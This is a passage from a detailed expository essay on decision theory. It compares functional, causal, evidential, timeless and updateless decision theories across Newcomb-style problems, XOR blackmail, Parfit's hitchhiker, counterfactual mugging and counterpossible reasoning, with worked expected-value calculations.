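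Within each nation, players who took both boxes left with $1,000 more on average than those who took one. The averages across all players seem to strongly favor taking one box, at $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. The comparison reverses when we sort the players by nation, as the death rates did when we sorted people by gene. If the predictor had followed each player's reasoning without error, no way of sorting the players would produce this reversal, because no two-boxer would have had a full box.

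An EDT agent who knows she is Scottish would also take both boxes, since her choice gives her no further evidence about box B. The example therefore separates EDT from FDT only if the agent doesn't know which group she belongs to, so an untested gene is a better example than nationality.

In a comment replying to MacAskill, Abram Demski doubts that one-boxing is right when the predictor uses such weak methods. He suggests separating problems where the choice is evidence about the prediction from problems where the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill had already considered the reply that FDT agents should take both boxes in the first kind of problem. He thinks this reply makes FDT much less appealing, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The table weakens this argument. Part of the case for one-boxing is that one-boxers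 get rich, and how much weight a player should give to that depends on why they got rich.

Demski also thinks that a trait may not be entirely separate from the agent's reasoning. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that it helps explain why this agent would take both boxes. If her output were "one box", the others who grew up with the tale might take one box too. Demski notes that this might not change the prediction. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, the group's choice matters only when the rest are almost evenly divided. For instance, if 45% of Scots would take one box when this group takes both, and 55% would when the group takes one, the agent's output determines whether box B is full.

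### How much the reasoning has to matter

The agent may not know whether the predictor looks at her reasoning or at a trait. Let r be the probability that the prediction tracks her output. Otherwise, the predictor looks only at the trait and fills box B with probability t. The agent's output changes neither r nor t.

One box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × t × $1,000,000

Two boxes: (1 − r) × t × $1,000,000 + $1,000

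The terms with t cancel, so one-boxing is better by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The two options are equal when r is 0.1%, the same threshold as for a predictor who sometimes tosses a coin. Unlike the coin, which carried no information about the agent, a trait can make the predictor extremely accurate. That accuracy affects t and the agent's beliefs about herself, but not the comparison between the two options.

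An agent who conditions on her act considers only the predictor's overall accuracy. If the predictor is always right when she tracks the output, and right about a fraction s of players when she uses the trait, the predictor's overall accuracy is r + (1 − r) × s. The table compares the two methods, assuming the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. A negative figure means taking both boxes is better.

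| Chance r that the prediction tracks the output | Accuracy when using the trait | Overall accuracy | Advantage of one box, by conditioning on the act | Advantage of one box, by setting the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | 99% | 99.0005% | $979,010 | −$500 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.01% | $979,200 | $9,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 50.5% | $9,000 | $9,000 |

An FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor is right 99% of the time by reading a gene. She takes one box when the predictor is right only 50.5% of the time but occasionally works through her reasoning. When the gene doesn't help the predictor, the two methods agree exactly, because the only remaining correlation runs through her output.

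The low threshold also limits how often MacAskill's predictors would lead an FDT agent to take both boxes. With the usual prizes, she takes one box if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor has considered how she reasons. The threshold is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If the transparent box held $500,000, r would have to exceed 50% for her to take one box.

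### Whether the switch is too abrupt

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. He imagines a physical process S, similar to the smoking lesion, which makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. An FDT agent should take both boxes, since S involves no prediction. Now suppose that S affects the money only through another person, who looks at S, sees that it will make a player take one box, and fills that player's opaque box. This person is making a prediction, so presumably the FDT agent should now take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding this person should change which choice is right.

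There are also many cases in between. The person who looks at S may understand only part of what she is doing, or S may grow gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point in such a series, a tiny physical change to S would switch the right choice from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

Demski replied that every theory that maximises expected utility switches sharply between options. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change in either can reverse the choice. Suppose a coin determines which of two causal structures the agent faces, and her act affects the prize in only one of them. A small change in the coin's bias can also reverse the choice under CDT, even if the correlation between her act and the prize stays the same.

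The formula for r supports this reply when r is a probability. As r rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of one-boxing rises steadily from −$1,000 to $999,000. The options are worth the same at r = 0.1%, where the advice switches, so an agent who is slightly wrong about r loses little. At r = 0.11%, for example, taking both boxes by mistake costs her $100 on average.

But MacAskill's series can be built so that the agent knows every physical fact about S and can be uncertain only about whether S counts as computing her decision. If this is a yes-or-no matter, r jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cases, and the advantage of one-boxing jumps by $1,000,000. A jump of that size can also occur under CDT. If pressing a button fills the box through a wire, cutting the wire changes what the agent should do, even if the gap in the wire is tiny. But anyone can test the effect of the wire by pressing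 the button with it intact and with it cut, whereas no comparable experiment shows where S begins to depend on a decision function.

An FDT agent can avoid the jump if dependence comes in degrees. In Demski's fairy tale example, the agent's output influences only some of the people the prediction is based on, and a predictor who only partly understands S might follow the agent's reasoning in some cases and miss it in others. It also need not matter that the link passes through another person. If the person who looks at S has only learned that S goes with one-boxing, she would fill the boxes the same way whatever the agent's algorithm returned, so the agent should take both. If she studies how S affects people's reasoning and works out where that reasoning leads, her prediction depends on the result. For cases between these two, there is still no agreed measure of how much her prediction depends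 on it.

### Predictors who read the code or stop partway

Even a predictor who has the agent's source code might not base her prediction on the agent's reasoning. Suppose she fills box B whenever the file contains a comment that says "written by a one-boxer". Comments have no effect when a program runs, so the comment is only another trait, and an FDT agent should take both boxes. If the predictor instead runs the code to the end, her prediction depends on its output, and the agent should take one box.

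The right choice is harder to identify if the predictor runs only part of the agent's program. Suppose the program estimates the value of each option, stores both estimates in memory, and then executes a final line, "return the option with the higher estimate". The predictor runs a copy of the program and stops just before the final line. She reads the two estimates and fills box B if the one for one-boxing is higher, and her prediction is always right.

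Code → Estimates → Output → Act → Payoff

Estimates → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

When the agent sets her output, she deletes the arrow that runs to it from the estimates. The prediction is not downstream of the output, so it does not change, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. The program therefore stores a higher estimate for two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor had executed one more line, the prediction would have been downstream of the output, and the agent would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

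The agent could instead make the cut further upstream. The table shows what she would do if she set each variable in turn.

| What the predictor uses | Agent sets her output | Agent sets her estimates | Agent sets her code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the whole run | One box | One box | One box |
| The estimates | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| A comment in the file | Two boxes | Two boxes | Depends on whether the alternative code has the same comment |

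Cutting at the output also makes the hypothetical contradictory. The agent supposes that her program returns "one box", but the estimates in its memory still favour two boxes, and its final line still returns the option with the higher estimate. Pearl's surgery on a sprinkler avoids this difficulty because someone can turn on a sprinkler by hand in the wrong season, whereas here nobody has interfered with the final line. Anyone inside the hypothetical who looked at the memory could tell that the program would never have returned "one box".

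Yudkowsky's rule for equivalent computations fixes this particular case. If one result implies another, and its opposite implies the other's opposite, he treats them as a single node. The program's final line guarantees that it returns "one box" if and only if the estimate for one-boxing is higher. So the answer to "which estimate is higher?" and the output should share a node, which puts the prediction downstream of that node. The agent then takes one box, whether or not the predictor runs the final line.

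The rule is less helpful if the predictor uses the estimates in another way. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the program's estimate for one-boxing is above $500,000. The program could return "one box" with estimates of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, or with estimates of $2,000 and $1,000. Because the output "one box" does not settle whether the estimate for one-boxing is above $500,000, the two facts are not equivalent and do not share a node. The agent needs a probability that links them, which neither the rule nor the surgery provides.

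In other cases, the rule merges statements that should have separate nodes. Drescher's agent, who had to choose between A7, worth 7, and A6, worth 6, knows that she always returns the more valuable action, so "I return A6" and "A6 is worth more than A7" seem equivalent for her. If they shared a node, supposing the first would make the second true, and she would again conclude that A6 is worth more than 7, which is the inference that surgery was meant to prevent.

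One way to limit the rule is to merge the output only with steps in the agent's own computation, and not with the facts about the world that those steps are meant to track. The agent can then suppose that her estimate for A6 is higher while A6 is still worth 6. This avoids the false conclusion about A6, but she has to imagine that she estimated wrongly. The contradiction is now between the facts and her estimates instead of between her estimates and the output. A deterministic program that reasons correctly will always face a contradiction somewhere when it supposes an output that it does not return. Where the contradiction is placed determines which predictors' predictions change with the supposed output and which stay fixed.

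The agent must also find the equivalences before she knows her output, because in ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other. If she has already proved that she returns "one box", she can prove that this is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, and the rule would merge her output with every true statement of arithmetic. The equivalence between the estimates and the output avoids this problem because she can prove it from the final line alone, without knowing which estimate is higher.

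A powerful agent can also lose the link by working out the prediction before she decides. Demski concedes that theories like FDT take both boxes more often than he would like, and says they fail in formal models of problems where the agent can simulate the predictor. He treats handling such problems as a requirement for a better account of these hypotheticals.

### Acts with other causes besides the algorithm

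In most of these graphs, the agent's act depends only on the output of her algorithm. In the cosmic ray problem, a cosmic ray can also affect her act. The agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny probability e that a ray will reverse her choice and leave her with a $1,000 medical bill.

Output → Act → Payoff

Cosmic ray → Act

Cosmic ray → Medical bill → Payoff

The ray affects both the act and the payoff, so it is a shared cause like the gene. When she sets her output, the probability of the ray stays at e:

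Output "$100": (1 − e) × $100 + e × ($1 − $1,000)

Output "$1": (1 − e) × $1 + e × ($100 − $1,000)

The medical bill has the same probability in both lines, so it cancels. Returning "$100" is better by $99 × (1 − 2e), so she returns "$100" as long as the ray's probability is below one half. If she conditions on her act instead, the answer depends on her prior probability of returning "$100". When the ray is very rare, she takes the $1 if that prior is less than about nine times e, because taking the $100 would then be such strong evidence of a ray that the expected medical bill would exceed the extra $99.

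A CDT agent who sets the physical act also gets the right answer when rays are rare, but not when they are common. Suppose a ray reverses 60% of choices. Setting the act to "take $100" removes the ray's influence on it, so she still calculates that this option is worth $99 more. She tries to take the $100 and usually ends up with $1. An FDT agent returns "$1" and usually ends up with $100. A causal theorist can fix this by treating "try to take $100" as the act, which moves the intervention closer to the algorithm's output.

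The predictor may base its prediction on the outside cause. One of MacAskill's predictors paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick it up. Suppose the colour overrides her decision with probability h, and otherwise her act follows her output. Her output does not affect the prediction, which depends on the paint, so returning "two boxes" is better by (1 − h) × $1,000. The size of this advantage depends only on how likely her output is to control her act, just as Fiona's gain from smoking was p × $1,000.

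A fault in the agent's hardware could work in either way. If it occurs after the algorithm has finished, it changes the act without changing the output, like the cosmic ray. If it occurs earlier and alters the program, it changes which computation runs, like the gene. An agent who is unsure whether her program has been altered should therefore allow for the chance that the output she is setting is not the one that controls her act.

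### Looking at one's own starting state

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objects that a CDT agent in the smoking lesion problem reaches the right choice by a faulty calculation. She evaluates smoking as if she had only the average chance of carrying the gene, but someone who chooses to smoke is more likely than average to carry it.

Yudkowsky's remedy, conditioning on the agent's known starting state before setting the output, builds on Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT. An agent who feels a desire for gum, the "tickle", can take that desire as evidence that she has the gene. Her decision to chew then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so she only has to consider the benefit of the gum. Yudkowsky's own example is a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Someone who notices that she wants grapes already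 has evidence that she carries the gene, and eating them wouldn't add to it, so she may as well eat them.

Eells extended the defence to agents who cannot detect the desire directly. In his version, they repeatedly reconsider their decision, and the same process leads them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky points out that this process may never settle. He wanted a version that lets people chew the gum and still take only one box, with a principled reason for the difference.

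In TDT, the agent learns what she can about the gene from her starting state, including her preferences, but she can't learn from it what her algorithm will return. When she then sets the output, her probability of having the gene doesn't change, but a prediction based on her reasoning does. If the predictor looks only at a trait that the agent can see in herself, she already knows what the predictor saw, and she takes both boxes.

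In the gum problem, conditioning on the agent's starting state doesn't change her choice, because gum helps people with and without the gene. It can matter if gum also has a drawback. Suppose the agent dislikes the taste so much that she would chew only to reduce her risk of death by more than 5 percentage points. Gum reduces the risk by 10 points for carriers and 3 points for others, so if her probability of having the gene is g, the expected reduction is 3 + 7g points. She should chew only if g is above 2/7, or about 29%.

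Now suppose that 10% of people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers get a sore throat whenever they are tired. If she ignores her own sore throats and uses the average of 10%, she expects a reduction of 3.7 points and doesn't chew. If she takes them into account, her probability of having the gene rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. She then expects a reduction of a little over 5 points, so she chews. Cutting the output off from its causes is harmless here, provided she has already learned what she can about those causes.

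A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the agent's preferences may not reveal so much. Perhaps everyone wants to smoke, and the gene only makes the desire stronger. The agent can see that she likes smoking, but she may not know whether the strength of her desire is typical of people with the gene or of people without it. In that case, after looking at her utility function, her estimate of the probability that she has the gene should stay close to the average.

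This reply shows that Yudkowsky was too quick to say that a liking for cigarettes would already tell her that she had the gene. It weakens the rest of his argument less. If the gene affects her decision only through the strength of her desire, and she knows that strength exactly and sees everything that follows from what she knows, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. But a real agent might know how strong her desire is without having worked out whether it is strong enough to make her smoke. If most people who smoke have the gene, discovering that she will smoke is then bad news. An agent who conditions on smoking would count this news against smoking, while an agent who sets her output would not, so she still needs the surgery after she has looked at her desires.

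Yudkowsky's formulation of TDT leaves out agents who can't inspect their preferences at all. Fiona's graph for the smoking lesion, with one output node for each set of preferences she might have, is an attempt to include them. But she can remain uncertain about her preferences only if she never looks at the calculation that determines her choice. To compare her options, she has to count smoking as worth either $1,000 or −$1, and if she checked, she would see which figure she had used. If it was $1,000, she would know that she had the lesion, p would rise to 1, and smoking would be better by the full $1,000.

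## When the agent has already seen part of the outcome

In most of the problems so far, the agent chooses before she learns anything about the prediction. If she has already seen what the predictor did, she can either hold that observation fixed while she compares her options or recompute it along with everything else that follows from her output. CDT and EDT agents hold it fixed. FDT agents recompute it. They use the observation only to pick which output node to set, and they calculate from the beliefs they had before they looked.

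### A full box in plain view

Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees $1,000,000 in box B and $1,000 in box A.

Once CDT and EDT agents update on seeing that box B is full, they value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking only box B at $1,000,000, so they take both. A good predictor foresees this, so these agents nearly always find box B empty.

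Fiona, the FDT agent, has a graph with two output nodes, one for each thing she might see:

Output on seeing a full box → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

Output on seeing a full box → Act → Payoff

Output on seeing an empty box → Act

Box B → Act

The last arrow is there because the contents of the box determine which output controls her act, much as the lesion determined which of two functions controlled the act in the smoking problem. The prediction depends only on the output for a full box.

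Fiona sees a full box, so she sets that output. She leaves the other node alone and gives it a probability q of being "two boxes". If she sets the output for a full box to "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. Otherwise the box is empty, and Fiona gets $1,000 if her other output tells her to take both:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

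If she sets it to "two boxes", an accurate predictor leaves the box empty, and only a mistaken one fills it:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 for every value of q. Fiona can also work out that q should be 1, because her output for an empty box has no effect on the prediction, so she may as well take the $1,000 when she sees one.

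In the second calculation, box B is 99% likely to be empty, even though Fiona can see the money inside it. As in the opaque version, that probability applies only within her hypothetical about an option she will reject.

Yudkowsky and Soares obscure this in one line of the paper, where they write out the quantity that Fiona maximises and add the condition that she has observed a full box. Their general equation for FDT does not contain that condition. If Fiona kept it, her hypothetical for two-boxing would include only the cases where the predictor had made a mistake, so she would value two-boxing at $1,001,000 and take both boxes. Their arithmetic gives the intended answer because it drops the condition.

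The difference between the methods also affects how much agents will pay to gain or avoid information. An EDT agent gets $990,000 on average when box B is opaque and $11,000 when she can see into it, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor knew she would wear it. Fiona averages $990,000 with an opaque box and $990,010 with a transparent one, so she would pay up to $10 to look.

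### Setting the outputs for all observations together

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they would rather have the agent compare whole decision rules, which they call policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already presented policy selection as a promising direction for decision theory. The transparent problem has four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
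|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $990,010 |
| Two boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 |

The policy in the third row breaks none of the problem's rules, though it can seem to make the problem incoherent, because the agent does the opposite of what the box's contents suggest, whether the box is full or empty. A commenter raised this objection below Drescher (2010), *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a Less Wrong post about a harder case. Drescher replied that the predictor simulates only what the agent would do in front of a full box. The predictor sees the simulated agent take both boxes and leaves the box empty. The real agent then takes the empty box alone.

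Here an agent can set one output at a time, because one-boxing when the box is full is best whatever she would do if it were empty. That method fails in some other problems. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky described an agent who has to pick red or green and will be shot if she picks the wrong colour. A predictor tells her that a simulation of her, given the same information, picked the wrong colour. If she leans towards green, she infers that red is correct, but if she switches to red, she infers that green is correct.

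Yudkowsky thought this problem was unsolvable and should remain so. An agent who hears the message will die, but she can affect how often she hears it. Suppose a fair coin determines the correct colour. The predictor simulates giving the agent the message, delivers it if the simulated agent picks the wrong colour, and otherwise stays silent. An agent who would pick green on hearing the message will hear it only when the correct colour is red. When the correct colour is green, she hears nothing, and she survives if she also picks green on silence. Picking green in both cases therefore saves her half the time, while picking green on the message and red on silence always gets her killed. If she sets only her output for silence, without knowing what she would do on hearing the message, the two colours look equally good. Wei Dai pointed out that a UDT agent would always return the same colour.

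### Parfit's hitchhiker and a blackmail letter

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay once they are safe, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent in the city sets her output for having arrived:

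Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays the driver. These are the figures for transparent boxes with $1,001,000 subtracted from each payoff and q set to 1, so anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes is treating two versions of the same calculation differently. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such people are influenced by how the stories are told.

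A TDT agent also pays. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, if she already knows some consequences of her output, she recomputes what they would have been if it had been different. In the city, she reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert. She doesn't need to have promised herself earlier that she would pay, and she would reason the same way if the driver had made the prediction without telling her.

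Recomputing an observation can be expensive when the predictor has made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a damaging secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer cannot stop the program and would also suffer from publication, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

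CDT and EDT agents pay when they receive the blackmail letter. An FDT agent calculates that if her output is "pay", she will receive the letter and lose $1,000. If it is "refuse", she will receive it only by mistake. When the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against a fraction e of those who would refuse, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so it is better if e is below 0.1%. With an error rate of 0.09%, for instance, refusing costs $900. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%.)

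At that 0.09% error rate, an agent unlucky enough to receive the letter still refuses to pay. She loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000, knowing that the prediction was wrong. Critics of FDT build their hardest cases on situations like this.

### Termites and a misleading correlation

In the problems above, the observation depends on the agent's output. But an observation can also make two independent facts look connected, as the slippery pavement did with rain and the sprinkler. If one of those facts is the agent's choice, she may seem to have some control over the other.

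Soares and Fallenstein's "XOR blackmail" problem shows how much this can cost. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, perfect predictor learns whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true (logicians call this "XOR"): the house has termites, or the agent would pay. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because the predictor did not put the termites there and is not threatening anyone.

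Suppose 10 houses in every 100 have termites. The table compares 100 owners who would pay with 100 who would refuse.

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to houses without termites | 90 | 0 |
| Letters to houses with termites | 0 | 10 |
| Houses with termites but no letter | 10 | 0 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $90,000 | $0 |
| Total damage from termites | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

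An EDT agent who has received the letter considers only the owners who received one. Among them, all who pay have sound houses and all who refuse have termites. She therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. But among all owners, those who would pay have termites just as often as those who would refuse, because willingness to pay affects only which houses receive letters.

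An FDT agent sets her output for receiving the letter. Her probability of termites, p, is not downstream of that output and stays the same:

Pay: (1 − p) × (−$1,000) + p × (−$1,000,000)

Refuse: p × (−$1,000,000)

Refusing is better by (1 − p) × $1,000, or $900 if p is 10%.

A CDT agent also refuses, since paying cannot remove termites, but her hypothetical is different. Suppose that an agent has termites, receives the letter and refuses. The three theories disagree about what would have happened if she had paid:

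| | Letter? | Termites? | Predictor right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act (EDT) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Setting the act (CDT) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Setting the output (FDT) | No | Yes | Yes |

A rule relates the choice, the letter and the termites, so if the choice changes, the letter or the termites must change too, or the predictor must have broken the rule. The CDT agent imagines the last of these, a perfect predictor making a mistake. This does her no harm here, but the same kind of hypothetical loses her the money in Newcomb's problem.

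Eells's tickle defence cannot help the EDT agent here, because the letter still links paying to having a sound house even if she knows her own mind perfectly. David Lewis complained that followers of EDT manage the news instead of improving their situation. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think he chose the wrong example. They argue that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem cannot by itself be a sign of managing the news, because theories such as FDT also recommend it. In XOR blackmail, EDT and FDT recommend different actions.

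### A digit of pi in place of the termites

Drescher found that a TDT agent could make the same mistake as the EDT agent, but about a mathematical fact. His problem uses transparent boxes again. The predictor perfectly simulates what the agent would do on seeing a full box. She also picks a very large number i at random and computes whether the i-th digit of pi is zero. She puts $1,000,000 in box B if either the agent would take one box or the digit is zero, but not both. The agent knows i but cannot compute the digit, so before looking at the boxes, the agent gives it a 10% chance of being zero. The agent then sees that box B is full.

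Under TDT, she sets her output and recomputes every computation that depends on it. When Drescher asked what "depends on" meant, Yudkowsky answered that one computation depends on another if, given what we already know, supposing different outputs for the second lets us infer new facts about the output of the first.

An agent who sees that the box is full can infer something about the digit from each choice she considers. If she supposes that she takes one box, then the predictor foresaw it and the digit is not zero, but if she takes both, the digit must be zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her output, so she has to change it whenever she changes the output. The box then stays full in both hypotheticals. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both. Drescher adds that if she badly wanted the digit to be zero, she would take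 both boxes for that reason too, as if she could choose a digit of pi.

If only the prediction changes with her output, the digit keeps its 10% chance of being zero. Assuming she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the sums are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

To support one-boxing, Drescher imagines many trials, each with a different agent and a different digit. The digit is zero in about a tenth of the trials for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, but one-boxers find a full box nine times in ten, and two-boxers only once in ten. A commenter replied that every two-boxer who sees a full box also has a digit of zero, and since he could already see the money, he could choose to join that group. The EDT agent with the termite letter reasons the same way. In both cases, the choice affects who gets into the group,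 and someone who looks only at its members will miss this.

Surgery stops the agent from inferring why she would have returned a given output. But if she treats everything she can infer from her output as depending on it, she can still reason forwards to the prediction and then backwards from the full box to the digit. As Yudkowsky noted in the discussion, we can infer an earthquake from a burglar alarm or an alarm from an earthquake, although the alarm doesn't cause the earthquake. So being able to infer one thing from another does not settle whether the first should change in a hypothetical that changes the second.

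### Two proposed repairs

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to repair it. One was to draw a graph of mathematics itself, showing which facts make other facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what she learns by observation. She knows that exactly one of Drescher's two conditions holds only because she has looked at a box, so the box belongs in the graph as a physical effect of both:

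Output → Prediction → Box B

Digit of pi → Box B

Setting the output now changes the prediction and the box but not the digit, and the agent takes one box.

In his summary, one computation can control another only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already run the first. Otherwise an agent could seem to control almost anything, such as the price of fish. Someone would only have to compute her decision, check the price, and tell her whether exactly one of "she cooperates" and "fish is expensive" was true.

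Yudkowsky thought the rule also handled another puzzle. A predictor simulates the agent and a stranger, Agent X, and tells the agent that the two will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X might be only a piece of paper with "defect" written on it. Several commenters argued that the agent should cooperate, because after the announcement only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible. Yudkowsky disagreed, because the agent's output doesn't affect what is written on the paper. He would treat the case differently if the agent could prove from the two programs that they return the same answer, without knowing which.

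The flaw in the commenters' argument is easier to see with a paper that reads "cooperate". Suppose the predictor makes the announcement only if it would be true, and the scores are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. An agent who would cooperate after hearing the announcement hears it and scores 3. An agent who would refuse to cooperate after hearing it never hears it, but still refuses and scores 5. If the paper reads "defect", both agents can score 1. So cooperating after the announcement makes sense only if there is a good enough chance that X runs the agent's algorithm or one linked to it.

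Drescher doubted that anyone could separate mathematical knowledge from observation. An agent who reads on a screen that an automatic theorem prover has found a conjecture true has observed the result, but surely she should be able to use it as mathematics. Conversely, the predictor might have simulated the whole universe and proved that its laws and starting conditions lead to a full box. The agent could learn this theorem without looking and then infer the digit from it by mathematics alone. Yudkowsky conceded that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc and that the agent's output is as fixed as the digit, so changing either makes the model inconsistent.

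A commenter proposed a simpler repair, which would forbid the agent from inferring one mathematical fact from another by way of an observation. Another commenter replied with a game in which this rule costs the agent money. The agent picks a box numbered 0, 1 or 2, and a hidden computation outputs E, also 0, 1 or 2. She wins $1, $10 or $100 if E plus her choice leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, respectively, when divided by 3. Before she chooses, a screen shows the remainder when E minus her predicted choice is divided by 3.

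If she treats E as unrelated to the screen, every box gives her an equal chance of each prize, worth $37 on average. But she can win $100 every time by picking the number after the one on the screen, with 0 following 2:

| Hidden result E | Screen | Her choice | E plus her choice | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | $100 |

Some other policies leave the predictor with no consistent number to display, so the game needs another rule for them. An agent can find the winning policy by comparing policies, without having to infer E from the screen.

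### Deciding without updating

UDT agents avoid the mistake about pi by comparing policies before accounting for what they have seen. Dai showed this in the discussion of Drescher's post by writing the problem as a short program that calls the agent's code, S. The program computes the digit and the prediction, fills or empties the box accordingly, runs S on a description of what she sees, and pays the agent. Dai added a $1 billion bonus for a digit of zero to represent the agent's strong wish for that digit.

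The agent asks which version of S would earn the most on average over the whole program. The digit is zero in a tenth of cases whatever S returns, so the bonus adds $100 million to both options. Without the bonus, one-boxing earns $900,100 and two-boxing earns $101,000, so she takes one box. She has received the input "box contains $1M", but she uses it only to look up the best policy's answer to it. While she is comparing policies, she does not yet treat the box as full, so she does not know that exactly one of the two conditions holds and cannot infer the digit from her output. FDT's equation blocks the inference in the same way.

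A UDT agent still learns from evidence in the ordinary sense. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to give the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. The agent never updates on the draws, but the policy she chooses gives the same probabilities that a Bayesian would reach by updating.

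An agent who refuses to update chooses differently from TDT when she has observed something that does not depend on her output. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

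Give $100: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

A UDT agent calculates this way, giving both sides of the coin their original weight, and hands over the $100. A TDT agent recomputes only what depends on her output. The coin doesn't depend on it, so she holds the coin at heads, concludes that paying would only cost her $100, and refuses. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she pays because her rescue does depend on her output.

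UDT still needs an account of what depends on what. Drescher pointed out that Dai had written the same S into the program twice, once for the agent and once inside the predictor. But the predictor could instead contain S1, separate code that in fact gives the same answers as S. Changing S's output would then not affect the prediction, and the agent would take both boxes. Drescher agreed that Dai's version was right, but he wanted a principle that explained why.

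Dai replied that a real agent would not receive a ready-made program, so she would consider every program that might describe her world and look for those that run her code on the input she has received. In a thought experiment, we assume that the predictor has given her good reason to trust its description of the problem. Another commenter argued that two programs that faithfully translate the same problem should give the same result for every possible output of S, or else the problem is underspecified. Drescher answered that his program and Dai's agree about whatever S actually returns and disagree only about what would happen if S returned something else.

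## Supposing an output that the algorithm does not give

Drescher's program and Dai's give different answers only about what would happen if S returned something it does not return. An FDT agent must answer such a question for every option she rejects. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the difficulty in symbols. Let f be the agent's decision function, x her situation, and b the option that f returns for x. To evaluate another option c, she asks, "What if f(x) = c?" But f is deterministic, so f(x) could no more be c than 678 × 987 could be a different number. Randomising doesn't help, because if she decides by tossing a coin, f has returned "toss a coin", and it will return that whenever its input is x.

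A counterpossible is a "what if" whose supposition is logically impossible. Classical logic cannot separate sensible answers to it from silly ones, because anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). For example, say the agent supposes that f(x) = c, although she can prove that f(x) = b. From the proof, she can conclude that either f(x) = b or box B contains a round square. Her supposition rules out f(x) = b, so it follows that box B contains a round square.

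Schwarz, who uses the round square in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians accept such inferences. They prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that taking both boxes would leave box B empty and also full, so she could not compare her options.

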